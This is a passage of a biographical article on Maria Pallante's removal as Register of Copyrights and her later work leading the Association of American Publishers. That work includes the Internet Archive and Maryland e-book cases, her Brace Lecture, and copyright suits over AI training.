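Pallante, by then head of the AAP, responded through its spokesperson, who said that the auditors had not interviewed her and that she learned of their conclusions "when everyone else did", according to Publishers Weekly's *Critical Report Could Derail Copyright Boss Bill* (2017). The auditors should have spoken to her, because she had overseen the project for most of its life. But the project's failure still weakens her case for the Office's independence. She had told Congress that the Office needed control of its own technology, and it had largely controlled this project and managed it badly.

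It is unclear what Hayden knew in October. The audit's serial number begins with 2016, so the inspector general had probably commissioned it before Pallante left. Hayden may have heard that the project was failing, but the auditors did not report until about three months after the removal. The Library declined to comment on the audit or Pallante's departure.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made a separate accusation at a committee meeting in March 2017. She said Library staff preparing the 2018 budget request had questioned a $25 million item from the Copyright Office. By her account, Pallante replied that it was "no big deal", just a placeholder that the Office would adjust once it had the money. Techdirt's *Another Major Scandal At The Copyright Office* called this a "fake budget" item. Pallante's spokesperson said she knew of "no basis for the false allegation".

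If Lofgren was right, this exchange is more likely than the audit to have influenced Hayden, because it must have happened while Pallante was still Register. But Lofgren was arguing against a bill that would have weakened Hayden's authority, and she did not say who had told her about the conversation. Her account does not prove that Pallante tried to mislead anyone.

### Reactions

Groups representing creators were dismayed. A lawyer for organisations that support strong copyright told Billboard that people in the creative community were "furious", especially about how Hayden had acted. The Authors Guild praised Pallante for respecting the rights of individual creators. The head of a foreign rights society called the removal "tragic" in an interview with Music Week, which noted that the music industry respected Pallante even when it disagreed with her.

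Library groups were more restrained. Emily Sheketoff of the American Library Association did not criticise Pallante by name but offered to help Hayden find a Register who would balance protection with "the broadest possible use" of information.

Conyers and Bob Goodlatte, the House Judiciary Committee's chairman, called the departure "a tremendous loss" in the *Goodlatte & Conyers Statement on the Resignation of Maria Pallante* (2016). They suggested that Congress look at how the government chose its Registers. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, said the episode showed the difficulty of keeping the Office in the Library.

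### The 2017 bill

In December 2016, Goodlatte and Conyers proposed giving the Office more autonomy. The President would nominate the Register and the Senate would confirm the choice, but the Office would stay in the legislative branch. The following March they introduced a narrower bill, the Register of Copyrights Selection and Accountability Act, which dealt only with the Register's appointment. It would have stopped Hayden from choosing Pallante's permanent successor (Information Today, 2017).

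Lofgren told the committee that Pallante had neglected the Office's duties while acting as an advocate, and that Hayden deserved a chance to modernize the Office. Goodlatte answered that Congress could have avoided the problem "if the prior register had not been forced out", and that every major copyright organisation supported the bill. Lofgren also proposed letting the Librarian remove the Register, asking how anyone could "truly supervise someone you can't fire". The committee approved the bill 27 to 1, with Lofgren voting against it.

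The House passed the bill by 378 to 48 on 26 April 2017, but the Senate did not. Hayden therefore kept the power to appoint the Register. In March 2019 she gave the permanent post to the acting Register, by then known as Karyn Temple. Temple left in early 2020, and Hayden appointed Shira Perlmutter later that year.

### Who controls the post?

President Trump dismissed Hayden by email on 8 May 2025, as the Associated Press reported. Two days later the White House dismissed Perlmutter too, though the law gave the Librarian the power to appoint the Register. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian and another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting head of the Copyright Office, according to POGO's *A Power Grab at the Library of Congress*. Library staff instead recognised Robert Newlen, Hayden's deputy, as acting Librarian.

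Perlmutter sued. A divided federal appeals court panel let her stay, stressing the Register's role as an adviser to Congress, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to allow her removal, according to a press report that Currier reposted. Perlmutter was still testifying to Congress as Register in May 2026. The Library of Congress Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of an Overseas Field Office* (2026) addressed Newlen as Acting Librarian that April.

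Pallante had identified this weakness in 2015, when she warned Conyers about presidential authority over the Library. But her remedy might not have protected Perlmutter. The 2017 bill would have let the President remove the Register directly. Even heading a fully independent agency might have given Perlmutter little protection, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly allowed Trump to fire the heads of such agencies.

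## What has she done as head of the Association of American Publishers?

Pallante became president of the AAP on 17 January 2017, less than three months after leaving the Library of Congress. She succeeded Tom Allen, a former congressman from Maine who was retiring after nearly eight years in the job. She was still president on 24 November 2026, when she congratulated a board member on a new international post, according to the AAP's *Christie Henry, AAP Board Member and Princeton University Press Director* (2026).

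The Association of American Publishers (2017) had about four hundred members when she arrived, from the big commercial houses to university presses and scholarly societies. A board drawn from its member publishers chose her. According to GW Law, she leads the association's policy and litigation priorities, so she has a large say in which bills it opposes and which court cases it supports. Only the owner of a right can sue over its infringement, so the AAP usually coordinates suits that publishers bring in their own names or files briefs in other people's cases.

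Before Pallante moved from the Copyright Office to the publishers' trade association, Public Knowledge had complained of a "revolving door" at the office. Publishers Weekly observed that her appointment seemed to support the complaint. The Associated Press (2017) reported both criticism that her priorities had been too close to the entertainment industry's and praise from Don Henley of the Eagles.

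Supporters answered by pointing to her record. In *Maria Pallante Named CEO and President of AAP*, the Authors Guild, her former employer, said she had backed individual creators throughout her career and cited the small claims plan. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought her views could be bought, but it does not address the wider worry that officials may go easy on an industry that might one day hire them. Still, the critics did not show that Pallante had favoured publishers in the hope of a job, and it was Hayden who ended her time in office.

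### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco, scanned printed books and lent the scans online under a system called controlled digital lending. For each paper copy it owned, the Archive kept the book in storage and lent the scan to one reader at a time, usually for up to two weeks, with software to prevent further copying. It also counted copies held by partner libraries, which let it lend more scans at once. The system was meant to give readers no more than they would get by borrowing the paper book.

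In March 2020, when the pandemic had closed most libraries, the Archive lifted the limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once. It called this the National Emergency Library. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued in June over 127 books, and the Archive soon restored the limit. The suit continued because the publishers also objected to the Archive's ordinary lending.

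The AAP coordinated the case, and Pallante spoke for it publicly. When the publishers filed the suit, she likened the Archive to the worst pirate sites. Publishers license e-books to libraries separately from printed books, often for two years or a fixed number of loans. The publishers argued that a library has less reason to pay for a licence if it can get a free scan of the whole book.

The Archive argued that its lending was fair use because it was a non-profit doing what libraries have always done, with books that it or its partners had already paid for. Its experts compared sales and library loans before and after it removed the disputed books, and found no sign that its lending had cost the publishers money. The Archive and its supporters also pointed to older books, many of which have no e-book edition, and to readers who live far from a good library.

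Judge John Koeltl ruled for the publishers on all four fair use factors in March 2023. He found that the Archive had copied whole books, many of them novels, for the same purpose as the originals, to let people read them. A federal appeals court upheld the result in September 2024, although, unlike Koeltl, it held that the Archive's lending was not commercial. The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

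The appeals court's reasoning was weakest on market harm. The publishers had offered no figures of their own to show lost sales, but the judges inferred harm because a free copy of a whole book is an obvious replacement for a paid one, and the Archive had to prove otherwise. That inference is reasonable for a current bestseller with an e-book on sale, but much less so for a forgotten book from the 1950s.

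Koeltl limited the final order to books that the publishers offered as e-books, although they had asked for a broader one. The AAP separately agreed not to support further lawsuits over the lending if the Archive removed other members' books on the same terms. By the Archive's count, its readers lost access to more than 500,000 books because of the case.

Pallante had not taken a side on digital resale in 2013, but she did take one on the closely related question raised by the Archive's lending. She had the law right, because no court had approved anything like the Archive's system and Congress had never extended the first sale doctrine to scans.

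### Maryland's e-book law

The AAP was itself the plaintiff in the second case. In 2021 Maryland's legislature voted unanimously to require any publisher that licensed an e-book or digital audiobook to consumers in the state to also offer it to public libraries on "reasonable terms". Publishers that refused faced fines.

Libraries had real complaints about e-book licensing. They often paid several times the consumer price for an e-book that expired after two years, while they could lend a printed book until it wore out. Publishers could also restrict licenses or refuse them entirely. In 2019 Macmillan limited each library system to a single copy of a new e-book for the first eight weeks, and for years Amazon's publishing arm would not license its e-books to libraries. Maryland argued that its law only stopped publishers from shutting out libraries while selling to everyone else, and that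 it did not set a price or give anything away.

The AAP sued Maryland's attorney general, Brian Frosh, in December 2021, arguing that federal copyright law pre-empted the state's law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Congress had given copyright owners the exclusive right to distribute their works, but Maryland required them to distribute to libraries or pay a penalty.

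Judge Deborah Boardman agreed and blocked the law in February 2022. She reasoned that a copyright owner's exclusive rights include the right to refuse a licence. An owner who must offer one has lost that right, even if the owner could avoid the requirement by withdrawing the book from the whole state. Congress can create exceptions to the exclusive rights, and has done so for libraries, but a state cannot add its own. In June she declared the law unconstitutional but saw no need for a permanent injunction, as Maryland had shown no sign of enforcing it.

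Pallante later described the law as a state compulsory licence and took the ruling as support for her belief that strong rights serve the public. The decision is narrower than that, because Boardman acknowledged the libraries' difficulties and left Congress to resolve them. Boardman's reasoning would not prevent Congress from passing the same rule.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, had also concluded in 2021 that state laws of this kind were probably pre-empted. She and Pallante agreed on this question at least, although Publishers Weekly had expected in 2017 that Pallante would face a Register who saw copyright differently.

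Library campaigners then turned to bills that restrict which contracts libraries may sign, rather than order publishers to license. Publishers Weekly reported that the AAP joined booksellers and the Authors Guild in the Protect the Creative Economy Coalition to fight these bills. Connecticut passed one in 2025, but it takes effect only once other states with a combined population of seven million have passed similar laws.

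### The Brace Lecture

Pallante explained the thinking behind both cases in her Brace Lecture of 13 December 2022, which is the fullest statement of her later views. Maryland had already lost by then, and the Archive ruling came three months later.

Pallante reads the Constitution to mean that copyright benefits the public by benefiting authors. Congress strengthened copyright in 1976 by letting whoever buys one of an author's rights, such as the film rights, enforce it separately. Nobody knows at the start which rights will prove valuable. One of her examples was *The Littlest Angel*, whose television special came late.

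Pallante argued that exclusive rights need time and that "expedience" threatens them, because a rule that makes authors license early, or on someone else's terms, can destroy a market before it has developed. She relied on *Stewart v. Abend*, a 1990 Supreme Court case about the film *Rear Window*, to argue that an owner may refuse to license a work and choose who gets a licence. She said that spreading a book as fast and widely as possible is not a particular aim of copyright if the owner does not want it.

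Pallante would accept exceptions that are "reasonably calibrated" and do not unreasonably harm the copyright owner, a test from the Berne Convention. But she thought compulsory licences and broad exceptions harm readers as well as authors, because people will write fewer good books if writing them pays less. She compared the damage to replacing a farm with a housing development, which is hard to undo.

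Her argument is strongest for new formats. If a state had fixed the terms for audiobooks when hardly anyone bought them, publishers might have invested less in making them. Some of her own examples support her argument less well. She spoke at length about authors inspiring one another, such as Margaret Atwood drawing on Orwell and Huxley, but Atwood needed no licence for that because copyright doesn't protect ideas. Those examples support wide access to books at least as well as they support control over them.

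Her position is also in tension with the music law of 2018, which relies on a compulsory licence and which she proudly claimed credit for in the same lecture. She could reply that the law built on an older compulsory licence, but a regulated licence still solved a practical problem that individual bargaining had not.

In *The Next Great Copyright Act* (2013), Pallante was open to some works entering the public domain earlier and to wider exceptions for libraries. In 2022, by contrast, she wanted works to stay "safely tethered" to their owners' rights until protection expires. She did not mention orphan works, which had occupied her for a decade. They are hard to fit into her later argument, because an owner nobody can find cannot grant or refuse a licence.

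Some of this came from her change of job, since the head of a trade association speaks for its members. Her opponents had also changed. In 2013 she was inviting Congress to write new copyright exceptions, whereas Maryland and the Archive had acted without Congress. She still treated authors as part of the public interest.

### Freedom to publish

Publishers and librarians are often allies when governments try to restrict books. Under Pallante, the AAP joined booksellers and authors in suing over a 2023 Texas law that would have made booksellers rate books for sexual content before selling them to schools. A federal appeals court kept the rating rule blocked in January 2024. The AAP also sued alongside libraries over an Arkansas law that exposed librarians and booksellers to prosecution for giving minors access to "harmful" material. A judge struck down the law's main provisions in December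 2024.

The association gives an annual award to a publisher abroad that has shown courage. The 2026 winner was Avesta, a publisher of Kurdish literature in Turkey, which had also won in 2005. According to the Association of American Publishers (2026), an attack on Avesta's warehouse in 2016 destroyed over 3,000 copies, and Turkish courts banned more than twenty of its books between 2017 and 2025. When presenting the award, Pallante said that the battle for free expression is "never truly won".

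### Artificial intelligence

Pallante has argued that companies should license the books they use to train AI models. In 2025 the AAP asked the White House to reject broad fair use arguments and condemn training on pirated copies, according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan*. When Hachette and Cengage moved to join a suit against Google in January 2026, she said that the industry's need for creative works "should point to a licensing conversation, not a rationalization", according to NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion* (2026). Publishers sued Meta in May, and Claims Journal's *Major Publishers Sue Meta for Copyright Infringement Over AI Training* (2026) quoted her accusing technology companies of preferring "pirate sites over scholarship and imagination". The AAP also helped organise a suit against WeLib, a pirate site that offered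 AI developers fast access to its books. The site never defended itself, and in November a judge ordered it to pay $19.5 million.

The AAP has filed briefs supporting copyright owners in several AI cases, including one on 29 October 2026 in the large group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The two companies say that training is fair use because their models "learn" from books and do not reproduce them (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The AAP answers that companies already pay for training material, in a market it valued at $5.2 billion for 2025. That market shows that licensing is practical, but it does not settle the legal question, because fair use requires no licence. In June 2025, two federal judges in California refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. One of them, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training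 on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but suggested a different kind of harm, called market dilution, in which machine-written books crowd out human ones. The AAP has adopted this argument and told the New York court that ChatGPT had produced substitutes for George R. R. Martin's unfinished novel *The Winds of Winter*. Authors Alliance, a group that supports fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition", according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise argues that the author of *Bridgerton* cannot stop other people from selling romances. The evidence of lost sales is thin so far. The judge struck out a study that suggested AI books were displacing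 human ones, after OpenAI alleged an undisclosed conflict over the study's funding, which the study's author denies. The AAP's own figures show consumer book revenue up 6.5% in the first eight months of 2026, though sales might have grown faster without AI, and the damage may come later.

On 1 September 2026 Donald Trump's Justice Department told the New York court that training is fair use. It called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" and said that compulsory payment would favour the largest companies and foreign rivals, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026). The filing surprised the Copyright Office, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). News publishers asked the judge to give the filing "no weight at all". Pallante's statement on the AAP's October brief did not mention the Justice Department, but she rejected its conclusion, saying that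 a fair use defence of such "far-reaching conduct" ignored the doctrine's basis in fairness. In late November Judge Sidney Stein had 56 outside briefs before him, 29 for the copyright owners and 19 for the AI companies, and had not yet ruled.
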